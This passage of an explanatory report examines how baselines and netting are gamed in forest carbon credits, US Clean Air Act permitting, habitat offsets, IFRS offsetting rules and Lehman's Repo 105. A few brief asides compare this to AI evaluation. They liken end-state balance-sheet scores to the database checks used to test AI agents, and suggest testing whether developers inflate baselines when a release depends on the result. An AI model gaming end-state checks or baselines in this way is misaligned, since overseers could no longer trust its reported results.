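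These problems are serious for the verdicts on individual projects but matter less for the overall conclusion. In the third objection, Mitchard and colleagues identified two calculation errors. One was that the study had compared real savings with the number of credits developers forecast instead of the smaller number they received. Correcting both errors raised the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still leaves about nine in ten without support.

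Developers and researchers each accuse the other of picking the wrong comparison. Developers chose reference areas near their projects because neighbours share laws, customs and local pressures. Researchers searched whole countries for land with similar terrain, forest cover and accessibility. One project in Peru had a reference area right next to it, but the average travel time to the nearest health facility was 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. Places that are easier to reach usually have more deforestation. Across 17 projects with maps of their reference areas, those areas were on average easier to reach and less forested than the projects.

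Matching on measured features can still miss a threat that only local people know about, such as a land dispute. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The 23 projects for which they had certified claims had together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers' estimates supported. They used accessibility as the benchmark for the hidden factor's strength because it had the strongest links with both deforestation and the location of projects.

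| Strength of the hidden factor | Projects whose claims it could justify | Projects still over-credited |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 5 | 18 |
| As strong as accessibility | 10 | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 15 | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 17 | 6 |

Nobody has identified a hidden factor even twice as strong as accessibility, so the local-threat argument probably can't justify the claims as a whole, though it could justify those of a particular project with good evidence of such a threat. Leakage would tend to cause the opposite error. If a project drives loggers into its control area, the control loses more forest and the project looks better than it is. The 2022 evaluation found little sign of this in forest within 10 kilometres of the projects, but leakage through timber or food markets could occur much further away.

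### Gaming, favourable sites and honest error

A developer can earn inflated credits by deliberately manipulating the baseline, by enrolling land that nobody was going to clear, or by honestly predicting a threat that never arrives. Economists call the first problem moral hazard and the second adverse selection. Munnings and colleagues tried to separate the two for HFC-23. Averaged over their three scenarios, manipulating the baseline years added about 3,400 tonnes of over-credited gas, and enrolling two factories that might otherwise have shut down added about 2,400 tonnes. The second figure is speculative because they thought the factories were unlikely to have closed.

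For forests, Swinfield and colleagues looked for the sources of the excess by changing one part of the calculation at a time. They had enough data to do this for 17 projects.

| Calculation | Median avoided deforestation per year |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate with matched controls | 0.18% |
| With the developer's figure for losses inside the project | 0.20% |
| With the developer's reference area as well | 0.64% |
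| With losses in that area adjusted to match the developers' maps | 0.35% |
| Certified figure, which also includes the developer's forecast | 0.95% |

The reference areas account for a rise of 0.44 percentage points and the forecasts for 0.60. Adjusting for the developers' maps lowers the figure, because those maps showed less deforestation than the public map. The split is rough because Swinfield and colleagues had to estimate losses in the reference areas and attributed the remainder to forecasting.

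A biased reference area does not prove that anyone chose it in bad faith. Conservation projects often end up on remote land because it is cheap and few people want it for anything else, and the rules allowed developers to compare it with less remote land. But honest forecasting errors should produce too few credits as well as too many, and 32 of the 42 projects with usable confidence intervals had significantly more credits than the evaluations supported. Some of this imbalance may come from the approved methods, which could mislead even a careful developer.

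Developers' choice among those methods is closer to gaming. Swinfield and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers tended to choose methods that gave higher estimates. They also found that most projects could have got a more credible figure by using another approved method, or the same one with different settings. Developers and certifiers both earned more when projects issued more credits. But choosing the most generous permitted method doesn't break any rules, and these studies don't document what the developers knew when they chose.

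| Design of the audit | What it can detect | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| The same factory with and without credits | A response to the payment | Deliberate waste from some changes in scheduling |
| A project and matched controls | The size of the excess | Gaming, favourable sites and honest error |
| A project and its own reference area | A biased comparison | A deliberate choice from a careless one |
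| One project under several approved methods | Room to pick a favourable baseline | A developer who compared the methods from one who did not |

The factory design is the most informative about motive because it compares the same factory in periods with and without credits. An equivalent test of AI developers would compare how a company measures its baseline when a release depends on the result and when nothing depends on it.

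### Baselines set by someone else

Verra and others are replacing the first-generation forest rules with baselines for a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province. Under Verra's new method, VM0048, and the separate standard ART TREES, the baseline is the jurisdiction's average yearly deforestation over the previous five or six years. The developer no longer picks a reference area, and data providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits do the analysis.

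Swinfield and colleagues regard these as substantial improvements, since they remove one of the two main sources of the excess. But the baseline is still a forecast that assumes the next few years will resemble the last few. In jurisdictions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. These errors would average out if jurisdictions joined at random, but a government that expects deforestation to fall anyway has more reason to join, and would earn credits for the fall. The prospect of joining could also encourage people to clear more forest first, which would raise the baseline just as higher output did at the refrigerant factories.

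VM0048 also allows projects inside a jurisdiction to get their baselines from a model that predicts where deforestation will occur, which brings back some of the forecasting that caused problems before. The case for the new rules is so far based on their design and on tests of similar forecasts, not on audits of the credits they have produced.

Swinfield and colleagues would prefer certifiers to measure deforestation in matched areas after the fact and only then issue credits. Certifiers are already adopting this approach for tree planting and for changes in how owners manage existing forests. It wouldn't delay the credits, because certifiers already have to measure what happened inside a project before issuing any. It would make a developer's income harder to predict, since an unexpected fall in deforestation in the matched areas would reduce the number of credits even if the developer had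 done everything it promised. It would also produce far fewer credits, so buyers would have to pay more for each one to keep the same projects running.

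## Netting rules for factories and habitats

American law has let factories net their emissions since the 1970s, under tighter conditions than most carbon markets impose. Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, a large plant needs a permit before it makes a change that increases its pollution. Where the air is clean, the plant must install the best available controls, show that it won't push pollution above national limits, and go through a public hearing. Where pollution already exceeds those limits, the plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate. A plant can avoid this review if decreases elsewhere on the site cancel the increase.

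### The two-step test

The test applies to each pollutant separately, so a cut in soot can't make up for a rise in sulphur dioxide. eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the current text of the federal rules for areas with clean air, sets out two steps.

In the first step, the owner subtracts baseline emissions from expected future emissions for each piece of equipment involved in the project, then adds up the differences. If the total is below a "significant" amount, the plant needs no permit under this programme. The threshold is 40 US tons a year (about 36 tonnes) for sulphur dioxide and 0.6 US tons a year for lead.

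If the project reaches the threshold, the owner goes on to the second step, which covers the whole site:

net increase = increase from the project + other recent increases − other recent decreases

The plant needs a permit only if this figure also reaches the threshold. "Recent" covers the period from five years before construction starts until the new emissions begin. The owner has to include every increase in that period, but a decrease counts only if it meets several conditions:

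- Regulators have not already relied on it when issuing the plant another permit of this kind.
- It is a cut from the old actual level or the old legal limit, whichever was lower, so a plant earns nothing for ending illegal pollution.
- Regulators can enforce it from the time construction begins.
- It matters about as much for public health and welfare as the increase does.

These conditions deal with double counting, inflated baselines and broken promises, but they do not fully test for additionality. So a plant that closed an old furnace three years ago because it was losing money can still use the closure to cancel a new increase in emissions.

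The owner also has some choice of baseline. It can be average emissions over any 24 consecutive months in the previous five years for a power plant, or the previous ten years for most other plants. Suppose a factory usually emits 200 tons a year but averaged 240 in its two busiest years, and a project will raise its emissions to 270. The increase is 70 tons over the usual level but 30 over the average for the busiest years, which is below the threshold. The rules allow this choice so that a recession just before a project doesn't count against the plant, but choosing the busiest years has the same effect on the score as baseline inflation.

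### The whole plant or each piece of equipment

The Clean Air Act requires review of a change to a "stationary source" that increases its emissions, but it doesn't specify whether the source is a whole plant or a single boiler. If it is the plant, regulators treat the site as if it were under a bubble and measure only the total emissions leaving it. Courts disagreed for years over which definition to use.

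In *ASARCO v. EPA* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the bubble for a related programme that sets performance standards for new equipment. A year later, in *Alabama Power v. Costle*, the same court required it for reviews in areas with clean air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to apply some of its requirements to any unit whose emissions rose, regardless of changes elsewhere on the site. The court replied that Congress wanted permits only where industrial changes might increase pollution in an area. A plant could offset an increase with contemporaneous decreases from its other components, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle*. The court also required the decreases to come from the same source, and let EPA exempt trivial increases.

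The D.C. Circuit (1982) reconciled the two rulings, which had seemed to conflict, by looking at the purpose of each programme. It held that a bubble was mandatory where the law aimed to maintain air quality and inappropriate where it aimed to improve it. The court therefore struck down a 1981 rule that let states use the bubble in areas with dirty air.

Environmental groups had a reasonable argument for that distinction. If a city's air is already unhealthy, holding a plant's emissions steady isn't enough. A decrease at one unit would have helped clean the air, but the bubble lets the plant use it to offset an increase at another. The plant also avoids fitting modern controls to the new equipment, so the city loses a chance to reduce pollution further.

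In its brief to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department objected that the appeals court's decision would require unit-by-unit reviews, including of many modifications that had no effect on air quality. EPA added that such reviews could discourage companies from replacing old, dirty equipment, in which case the stricter rule could leave the air worse.

The Supreme Court upheld the bubble in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). The justices found that Congress had no specific intention about it, and that EPA's choice was a reasonable compromise between economic growth and cleaner air. They left the policy question of which unit of account was better for the environment to legislators and administrators. The ruling became famous for the principle that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court abandoned that principle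 in 2024 but left the holding about the bubble in place.

### From the whole plant to the project

For decades, EPA held that only increases counted at the first step. Decreases counted at the second step, along with other recent changes on the site. EPA (2020) formally changed this with a rule on "project emissions accounting", which followed a 2018 memorandum by the agency's head, Scott Pruitt. An owner can now subtract decreases at the first step if they belong to the same project.

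Suppose a plant installs a boiler that can emit 60 tons of sulphur dioxide a year and, as part of the same project, closes a furnace that has been emitting 25 tons a year. The next table compares the two approaches in three invented cases.

| Case | Increases only at step one | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace closes before the boiler starts | Step one: 60. Step two: 60 − 25 = 35. No permit | Step one: 60 − 25 = 35. No permit |
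| The same, but the plant also added a 30-ton production line two years ago | Step one: 60. Step two: 60 − 25 + 30 = 65. Permit | Step one: 35. No permit |
| No production line, but the furnace closes two years after the boiler starts | Step one: 60. Step two: 60, because the closure comes too late. Permit | Step one: 35, if the late closure counts. No permit |

In the first case, the rule only saves paperwork. In the second, the site's emissions have risen by 65 tons, but the owner never reaches the step that would count the production line. In the third, the neighbours are exposed to an extra 60 tons of emissions a year until the furnace closes.

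The 2020 rule's smaller unit of account can make cancellation easier because the owner defines the project, though a smaller unit usually makes it harder. An owner who includes the furnace and leaves out the production line gets credit for the furnace's decrease without counting the production line's increase. The conditions on enforceability and timing also apply only at the second step.

The third case resembles a real one at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Cumberland coal plant. The authority, a federal power company, has been building two gas turbines there without a New Source Review permit by relying on the future closure of coal units. In the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the judges accepted that the old and new units could both run for a time and increase emissions. They treated a nearby resident's fear of that pollution as enough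 to let the case go ahead.

The court still ruled against the environmental groups, upholding the rule on 28 July 2026. It reasoned that a project which doesn't itself increase emissions can't increase the emissions of the whole source. This is true of the project's own contribution, and it rebuts the claim that the first step contradicts the second. But it doesn't solve the practical problem in the second case, where two changes together add 65 tons and neither gets a review.

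The court was more cautious about timing. It declined to require every decrease to come before the increase, but recognised that a long delay might make a particular use of the rule unlawful. Liskow & Lewis' *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises plants to keep checking whether their decreases meet the timing and credit requirements. A case like Cumberland may therefore return to court.

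EPA (2024) proposed to close some of these gaps by defining "project", requiring more records and making decreases at the first step enforceable. The agency withdrew the proposal in July 2025 for "insufficient justification", according to its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)*. In September 2025 it also reinstated a 2017 policy of not second-guessing owners' forecasts, according to *New Source Review* by Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. Much of the first step now depends on a forecast by the company that wants to avoid a permit.

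E&E News' *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* reports that industry groups had long argued that permit costs stopped facilities from making upgrades. These groups see the rule as removing an obstacle to cleaner equipment. Environmental groups told the court that power plants, refineries and factories had already used the rule to avoid review. This is evidence of lawful netting and, in some cases, of a temporary rise in pollution, but it doesn't show that any plant invented a decrease or disguised unrelated work as one project.

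### Splitting and bundling projects

A plant that wants to add 70 tons of emissions could stay under the 40-ton threshold by splitting the work into two projects of 35. In 2006, EPA proposed to clarify when it would add several projects together. Under the policy it issued in 2009, which took effect only in 2018, EPA treats nominally separate activities as one project if they are "substantially related". The activities must have an apparent technical or economic connection, as when a new furnace makes sense only with a new conveyor to feed it. EPA presumes that activities more than three years apart are unrelated unless evidence shows otherwise.

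The same test now has to prevent bundling. Before 2020, an owner mostly gained by claiming that two increases were separate. Under the 2020 rule, an owner can also gain by claiming that an increase and a decrease belong together. If regulators apply one definition of a project to both claims, an owner can't easily call two activities related only when that helps.

But EPA only encourages states to use the test, and states issue most of the permits. The withdrawn 2024 proposal would have written the test into the regulations. At the oral argument, Judge Brad Garcia pressed the lawyers on how closely a decrease must relate to the project, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Probes Accountability in EPA Air Pollution Accounting Rule* (2026).

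Even a strict test would miss slow growth, such as 35 tons added every four years for unrelated reasons. As an optional remedy, the rules let an owner accept a cap on the whole plant's emissions of a pollutant, usually for ten years, and then make changes under the cap without testing each one. The owner can still net one unit against another, but can't exceed the cap by dividing the work into smaller pieces.

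### Old cars and oil terminals in Los Angeles

The federal test at least requires the increase and the decrease to occur at the same site. In 1993 the air regulator for greater Los Angeles adopted Rule 1610, which let companies offset pollution from refineries and other fixed sites by paying to scrap old cars. Old cars produce far more pollution per mile than new ones, and buying them was often cheaper than installing pollution controls.

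*Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice* (Drury, Belliveau and colleagues, 1999) reports that several oil companies bought car-scrapping credits instead of using equipment to capture the vapour that escapes when a terminal loads oil onto a tanker. The vapour contains benzene, which causes cancer. The terminals were close to one another, near neighbourhoods where most residents were people of colour, while the scrapped cars had been driven all over the region.

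Two ways of cutting emissions can have the same regional total but very different effects on one district. Suppose a company can either install equipment that captures 100 tons of vapour at its terminal or scrap cars that emitted 100 tons, spread evenly across 50 districts. Either choice cuts the regional total by 100 tons. But scrapping the cars cuts emissions in each district by only 2 tons, so the terminal's district is left with 98 tons more than if the company had installed the equipment.

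Drury and colleagues also questioned whether the total was right. Some of the cars were near the end of their lives and might soon have left the road anyway, in which case the credits failed the test of additionality. These critics were not neutral, since they worked for an environmental group that had brought legal complaints against the scheme. But the harm would have been concentrated even if everyone had acted in good faith and every credit had been accurate.

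Defenders of this kind of trading reply that the rule was meant to reduce smog. Smog forms as pollutants mix and react over a wide area, so a ton of vapour from a car can matter about as much as a ton from a terminal. A regulator can also demand more reductions for the same money when they are cheaper, and people near the terminals breathe the regional smog too. Some evidence suggests that trading need not concentrate pollution. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) studied a separate Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxides. Emissions at the participating plants fell by about 20% relative to similar plants elsewhere in California, and the reductions did not differ significantly with the income or race of the people living nearby.

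The defence works for smog but not for benzene, which does most of its damage close to where it escapes. The rule counted both vapours by weight, so it treated them as the same. A regulator could keep the regional trade for smog and set a separate limit on benzene at each site. This would allow most of the savings without exposing one neighbourhood to the extra benzene.

### Habitats and the baseline of decline

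Developers who destroy habitat can often compensate by creating, restoring or protecting habitat elsewhere. The usual aim is "no net loss" of biodiversity. Habitats are less interchangeable than tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an exchange rate between habitats is much harder to defend. Two woods can contain different species, and a newly planted wood may need a century to resemble an old one.

The steeper the decline assumed in the baseline, the more credit a developer earns for protecting an existing wood, as with forest carbon credits. In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) calculated the rates of decline implied by Australian offset policies. Some policies assumed that unprotected vegetation would lose up to 4.2% of its extent or condition each year. On average, the assumed declines were more than five times as steep as recent vegetation losses.

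Suppose a developer protects 100 hectares for 20 years, and the true rate of loss without protection would be 0.8% a year.

| Assumed yearly loss | Left after 20 years without protection | Credit for protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 85 hectares | 15 hectares |
| 4.2% | 42 hectares | 58 hectares |

With the steeper baseline, the developer may clear 58 hectares in return for saving 15. The government's formula can produce this error without manipulation by the developer.

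If a region is losing habitat every year, an offset measured against that trend only keeps the region on it. Even when the baseline is accurate, the developer can truthfully report no net loss while the region has less habitat than before. Maron and colleagues therefore want policies to specify their baseline. A government that wants to keep the habitat it has now has to use today's level as its baseline and require new habitat to replace whatever developers destroy.

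Studies of measured outcomes are not encouraging. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, 2019) reviewed published evaluations from around the world. About a third of the policies and projects reported success, mostly in wetlands, and most evaluations measured the area of habitat rather than its condition or the species in it. No forest offset was shown to achieve no net loss, nor was any offset that relied on protecting existing habitat. Success was most often attributed to large multipliers, which require several hectares of new habitat for each hectare destroyed.

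A later study, *On track to achieve no net loss of forest at Madagascar's biggest mine* (Devenish, Desbureaux and colleagues, 2022), found a better result for a single large project. It compared the mine's protected forests with similar forests elsewhere and estimated that the offsets had prevented the loss of about 1,644 hectares, or 79% of the 2,064 hectares the mine had cleared, though the amount saved could plausibly have been as low as 674. Protection can therefore work where the threat is real and someone measures the effect afterwards. The study counted hectares of forest, so it can't show whether the saved forest supports the same species as the cleared forest did.

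### England's limits on trading

England has tried to limit these trades through its rules on biodiversity net gain. Since February 2024, most large developments have had to leave habitat worth at least 10% more than the habitat on the site before building. The rules have applied to smaller developments since April 2024. Developers must secure significant gains for at least 30 years. They can create habitat on the site, create or buy it elsewhere, or, as a last resort, buy credits from the government.

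A government formula converts habitat into units. In simplified form:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition

One hectare of fairly diverse grassland in moderate condition scores 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 units, so a developer who destroys it must provide 8.8 units. The formula reduces the credit for new habitat that is slow or difficult to create, and for habitat far from the development.

Two hectares of ordinary grass in moderate condition also score 8 units (2 × 2 × 2), so under the formula alone a developer could replace the diverse grassland with a larger area of something common, but the trading rules forbid this. Developers must replace medium-distinctiveness habitat with the same broad type or something more distinctive, and high-distinctiveness habitat with the same type. Hedgerows and watercourses have separate units, so planting a hedge can't make up for damaging a stream.

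Irreplaceable habitats, such as ancient woodland and blanket bog, are excluded from the 10% calculation. A developer who damages one has to agree specific compensation with the planning authority, and units from other habitats cannot offset the loss. Planning policy allows such damage only in exceptional cases.

The baseline is the habitat on the site before development, not a forecast of decline. This removes the problem that Maron and colleagues found, but it gives a landowner a reason to clear the site before the survey. If someone has degraded a site without planning permission since 30 January 2020, the law uses the habitat's value before the damage. This rule depends on old photographs or surveys good enough to show what was there.

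The early results are mostly promised gains. *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues, 2021) studied developments in six English councils that had adopted similar rules before the national requirement. The plans reduced the area of non-urban habitat by 34% and compensated with smaller areas that were supposed to become more valuable later. Developers planned to deliver about 95% of the biodiversity units on or beside their own sites, where councils had little capacity to check them.

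*Lost Nature* (2024), a survey of 42 new housing developments by University of Sheffield researchers for the campaign group Wild Justice, found only 53% of the promised ecological features. Most of the homes had permission under older rules, so the survey can't measure the national scheme, but it suggests that many offsets go undelivered when nobody inspects them. The National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024) also raised concerns about local authorities' capacity to inspect offsets.

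In December 2025 the government moved to narrow the scheme, announcing an exemption for sites smaller than 0.2 hectares and plans to consult on another for some housing on previously developed land. Ministers want to reduce costs for small builders, for whom a survey and a few units can be disproportionately expensive. An area threshold also gives developers a reason to divide one site into several applications. Planning authorities would then have to decide which applications belong to one project, as American air regulators do.

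## Accounting rules for netting and the cases that tested them

American air regulators let a plant subtract its decreases, subject to conditions, whereas accounting standards start by requiring companies to show what they own and what they owe separately. In 2024 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issued *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, which forbids companies to offset assets against liabilities, or income against expenses, unless another standard requires or permits it. Britain's accounting regulator, the FRC, notes in *Offsetting in the financial statements* (2024) that IFRS 18, which applies to financial years starting in 2027 or later, keeps the ban substantially unchanged from the standard it replaces.

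The IASB restricts netting because it makes it harder for readers to understand what a company has done and to predict its future cash flows. Suppose company X is owed $1,000 and owes $950, while company Y is owed $50 and owes nothing. Both have a net position of $50. If each company fails to collect a tenth of what it is owed, Y still has $45, but X is $50 short of what it owes. A reader who saw only the net figures could not tell that X was in more danger.

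Some subtractions don't count as offsetting. If customers owe a company $100 and it doesn't expect to collect $5 of it, the company can report the debt as $95, because the $5 corrects the value of the same asset. But it can't subtract money it owes from the $100 simply because the two amounts are similar.

The FRC regularly finds material errors in how companies apply the ban, even in fairly simple cases. One property company had subtracted its service charge income from the property expenses it reported. When the FRC asked why, the company accepted that no exception applied and agreed to restate the figures. The FRC describes these cases as errors and doesn't say the companies meant to mislead anyone.

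### The test for offsetting

The main exception for financial assets and debts is in IAS 32, an older IFRS standard. A company must show a single net amount if it meets two conditions, and may not do so otherwise:

- It currently has a legally enforceable right to set one amount off against the other.
- It intends either to settle the net amount or to collect the asset and pay the debt simultaneously.

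A company needs both the right to net and the intention to do so. If it doesn't plan to use the right, it will still pay and receive the full amounts, and if it lacks the right, the other party could insist on full payment. When both conditions hold, the company in effect has only one asset or one debt.

HMRC's *Accounting for corporate finance*, a manual from the British tax authority, explains that "simultaneously" in the timing condition means at the same moment. A company that pays a debt in the morning and expects to collect the matching asset in the afternoon could lose the full amount if the other party fails at noon.

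IAS 32 also lists situations in which offsetting is usually inappropriate. These include contracts that carry the same kind of risk but involve different parties, and losses that a company expects its insurer to cover. If an explosion leaves a company owing its neighbours $40 million, the company can't use a $40 million insurance claim to remove that debt from its balance sheet. The insurer might refuse to pay, and the company would still owe its neighbours the money.

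A 2016 decision by the committee that interprets the standards illustrates the intention condition. A group of companies had separate bank accounts, some in credit and some overdrawn, and a legal right to set them off. It regularly moved the balances into one account, but not on the reporting date, and it expected its subsidiaries to keep using their accounts before the next transfer. The committee concluded that the group could not claim that it intended to settle all of the year-end balances net. Its past transfers did not establish that intention, because the balances would probably change before the next transfer.

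### One bank under two sets of rules

American rules allow more netting of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) than IAS 32 does. Two banks often have thousands of these contracts with each other under a master netting agreement, which combines them into a single payment if either bank defaults. IAS 32 doesn't normally allow netting on that basis, because without a default the contracts continue separately. An IFRS Foundation staff paper describes the American exception, which lets a bank net derivatives with the same party under such an agreement, along with cash posted as collateral by either side. Deloitte's *Banking & Securities Spotlight* adds that American netting is an accounting policy choice, whereas IAS 32 requires offsetting when its test is met.

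Suppose a bank has derivatives with one counterparty. Some are worth $100 million to the bank, and it owes $90 million on the rest. The bank's agreement with the counterparty allows netting only after a default. The table shows the bank's balance sheet in millions of dollars.

| | International rules | American rules, with netting |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative assets | 100 | 10 |
| Other assets | 200 | 200 |
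| **Total assets** | **300** | **210** |
| Derivative liabilities | 90 | 0 |
| Other debts | 190 | 190 |
| Equity | 20 | 20 |
| Equity as a share of total assets | 6.7% | 9.5% |

The bank has the same contracts and the same $20 million of equity to absorb losses, but it looks much safer under the American rules.

Real banks show a similar difference. The FDIC's *Global Capital Index*, from the agency that insures American bank deposits, compares the assets that the largest US banks report under American rules with an estimate of what they would report under IFRS. At the end of 2017, the total was $11.0 trillion under American rules and $12.9 trillion under IFRS. Tangible capital was 8.13% of assets under American rules and 6.92% under IFRS. The choice of rules can also change how banks compare with each other. Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had almost the same ratio under American rules, at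 8.45% and 8.47%, but under IFRS Goldman's fell to 5.79% while Wells Fargo's was still 8.36%.

Even the direction of change can depend on the rules. Six months earlier, the FDIC had put the banks' combined ratio at 8.24% under American rules and 6.62% under IFRS. By December, the banks had become slightly weaker by one measure and stronger by the other. This is not evidence of gaming, since the banks were using a method that American rules openly allow.

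The IASB and its American counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), tried to agree on one test. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they proposed joint criteria in 2011 that were narrower than the American ones, but after comments they kept their separate rules and required companies to disclose the gross figures instead. The international disclosure rule is in IFRS 7, which calls for a table like the one below, filled in for the same bank's derivative assets.

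| Disclosure for derivative assets ($ million) | International rules | American rules, with netting |
|---|---|---|
| Gross amount | 100 | 100 |
| Amount set off on the balance sheet | 0 | 90 |
| Amount shown on the balance sheet | 100 | 10 |
| Further amount covered by the netting agreement | 90 | 0 |
| Amount left after all netting | 10 | 10 |

The two columns start and finish with the same figures, so a reader can compare the banks without the boards having to agree on which figure is right. But the disclosure helps only people who read the notes. A lender or regulator that takes a ratio straight from the balance sheet will still get different answers.

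### Choosing the package in advance

A company that could decide after the fact which items belonged together would choose whichever combination looked best. Two accounting rules make this harder.

The first concerns hedges, contracts a company uses to reduce a risk it already has. An airline that will need fuel next year might sign a contract now that gains value if fuel becomes more expensive. Ordinarily, the airline would report this year's gain or loss on the contract this year, although the fuel cost it offsets comes later. Hedge accounting lets the airline report both in the same period.

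Suppose the airline has two such contracts, and one has gained $10 million and the other has lost the same amount. If it could choose its hedges at the end of the year, it could postpone the loss by calling the losing contract a hedge, and report the gain at once. The rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Qualifying criteria for hedge accounting* (2017), requires a company to designate and document the hedge at the outset. The document must identify the contract, the item it protects and the risk involved, and explain how the company will judge whether the hedge works. The airline therefore has to choose its hedges before it knows which contract will lose money.

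Pairing individual items doesn't suit every company. Many banks offset the interest-rate risks on thousands of loans and deposits against each other and manage only the difference. The IASB's draft standard *Risk Mitigation Accounting* (2025) proposes separate rules for risks that companies manage this way.

The second rule, from IFRS 15, concerns revenue. A seller must treat contracts with the same customer as one if it signs them at about the same time and they are linked. They are linked if the seller negotiated them as a package with a single commercial aim, if the payment under one depends on the other, or if together they promise a single product or service. The seller must then separate any distinct promises within the combined contract. A promise is distinct if the customer could benefit from it on its own or with other things that are easy to get, and if it isn't closely tied to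 the seller's other promises.

Suppose a manufacturer normally sells a machine for $80,000 and three years of maintenance for $40,000. It signs two contracts with a customer on the same day, charging $100,000 for the machine and $20,000 for the maintenance. The customer pays the usual total, but the manufacturer would like to report $100,000 of revenue when it delivers the machine. IFRS 15 requires it to combine the contracts and divide the $120,000 according to the normal prices, so it reports $80,000 on delivery and $40,000 over the three years, regardless of how the contracts split the total.

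The same two steps would resolve much of the earlier example, in which a release has components A and B. A scorer would first ask whether the developer planned them together, and then whether B is useful without A. Since B works alone, the scorer would judge it separately.

### Lehman Brothers and the last day of the quarter

A balance sheet shows a company's position on one day, so it is an end-state score, like the database comparisons used to test AI agents. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, exploited this with a transaction it called Repo 105. Valukas (2010) gives the fullest account in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, written for the bankruptcy court.

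A repo is a loan in which the borrower hands over securities and agrees to buy them back, usually within days. Accountants treat an ordinary repo as a loan, so the borrower's balance sheet shows both the securities and the debt. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. Because this margin was unusually large, Lehman booked the transaction as a sale, although it still had to buy the securities back.

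Suppose a bank has $200 billion of securities, $190 billion of debts and $10 billion of equity, so its assets are 20 times its equity. It exchanges $50 billion of securities for about the same amount of cash, which it uses to repay other debts. If it treats the transaction as a loan, the new debt replaces the old debts and its assets remain 20 times its equity. If it treats the transaction as a sale, both assets and debts fall by $50 billion, and the ratio drops to 15. About a week later, the bank borrows to buy the securities back, and the ratio returns to 20.

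The next table shows the effect on Lehman's net leverage, which the firm calculated by dividing a reduced measure of its assets by its tangible equity.

| End of quarter | Removed by Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor had noted that a change of 0.1 in this ratio would usually be material, and Repo 105 lowered it by 1.7 to 1.9. The fall in leverage over the period was mostly real, since the ratio would have dropped by nearly four points even without Repo 105. But at each date Lehman had considerably more debt relative to its equity than it reported.

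The evidence about motive is much better than in most of the carbon cases. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, and Lehman could have borrowed against the same securities from largely the same lenders, so a need for cash doesn't explain why it used Repo 105. Its use of the transactions jumped at the end of each quarter. In emails, Lehman employees discussed them as a way to meet balance-sheet targets, and one manager who needed another $2 billion wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." An executive who soon became Lehman's president called Repo 105 "another drug we r on".

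Lehman also broke its own internal limits on these transactions. By early 2008 the limit was $25 billion, about half of what Lehman removed from its balance sheet at each of the next two quarter-ends. Valukas could find no business reason for the limits except to keep the transactions from attracting attention. Lehman had failed to find an American law firm willing to confirm that the transactions were true sales, so it ran them through its London business, relying on an opinion under English law. Its directors, the rating agencies and government regulators told Valukas they had not known about the practice.

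Valukas, the examiner, concluded that the evidence supported a credible claim that Lehman's reports were misleading, because Lehman had not disclosed the transactions or their effect on its leverage. He did not decide whether Lehman had broken the accounting rule on sales. His conclusion is not a court verdict, but the figures and emails leave little doubt that Lehman was gaming the measurement date.

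In Repo 105, Lehman temporarily removed securities from its balance sheet and used the cash it received to reduce its debts. This was derecognition, which IAS 32 distinguishes from offsetting, or netting, where one recognised item is subtracted from another. Rules on disclosing gross amounts would not by themselves have exposed Repo 105, because the gross figures also left out the debt to the repo lender.

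Under the old American accounting rule for repos, a borrower kept control of its securities only if it held enough cash to buy replacements should the lender fail to return them. Lehman held only $100 for every $105 of securities, so it could argue that it had given up control. FASB's *Transfers and Servicing (Topic 860)* (2011) removed the cash requirement, so a larger margin no longer turns a loan into a sale.

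### Banks that shrink on reporting dates

A bank can also shrink its balance sheet for a few days by letting short-term loans expire before the reporting date and making new ones afterwards, without disguising anything as a sale. Regulators call this window dressing.

The ECB found clear year-end falls in repos at 23 large European banks between 2014 and 2023, sometimes of more than 20% compared with the third quarter. Lower customer demand may explain part of the fall, but the ECB notes that many studies attribute a substantial part to window dressing. Large banks have an incentive to do this because they need more capital if they score higher for size and importance to the financial system. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested for a causal link between these scores and the banks' behaviour.

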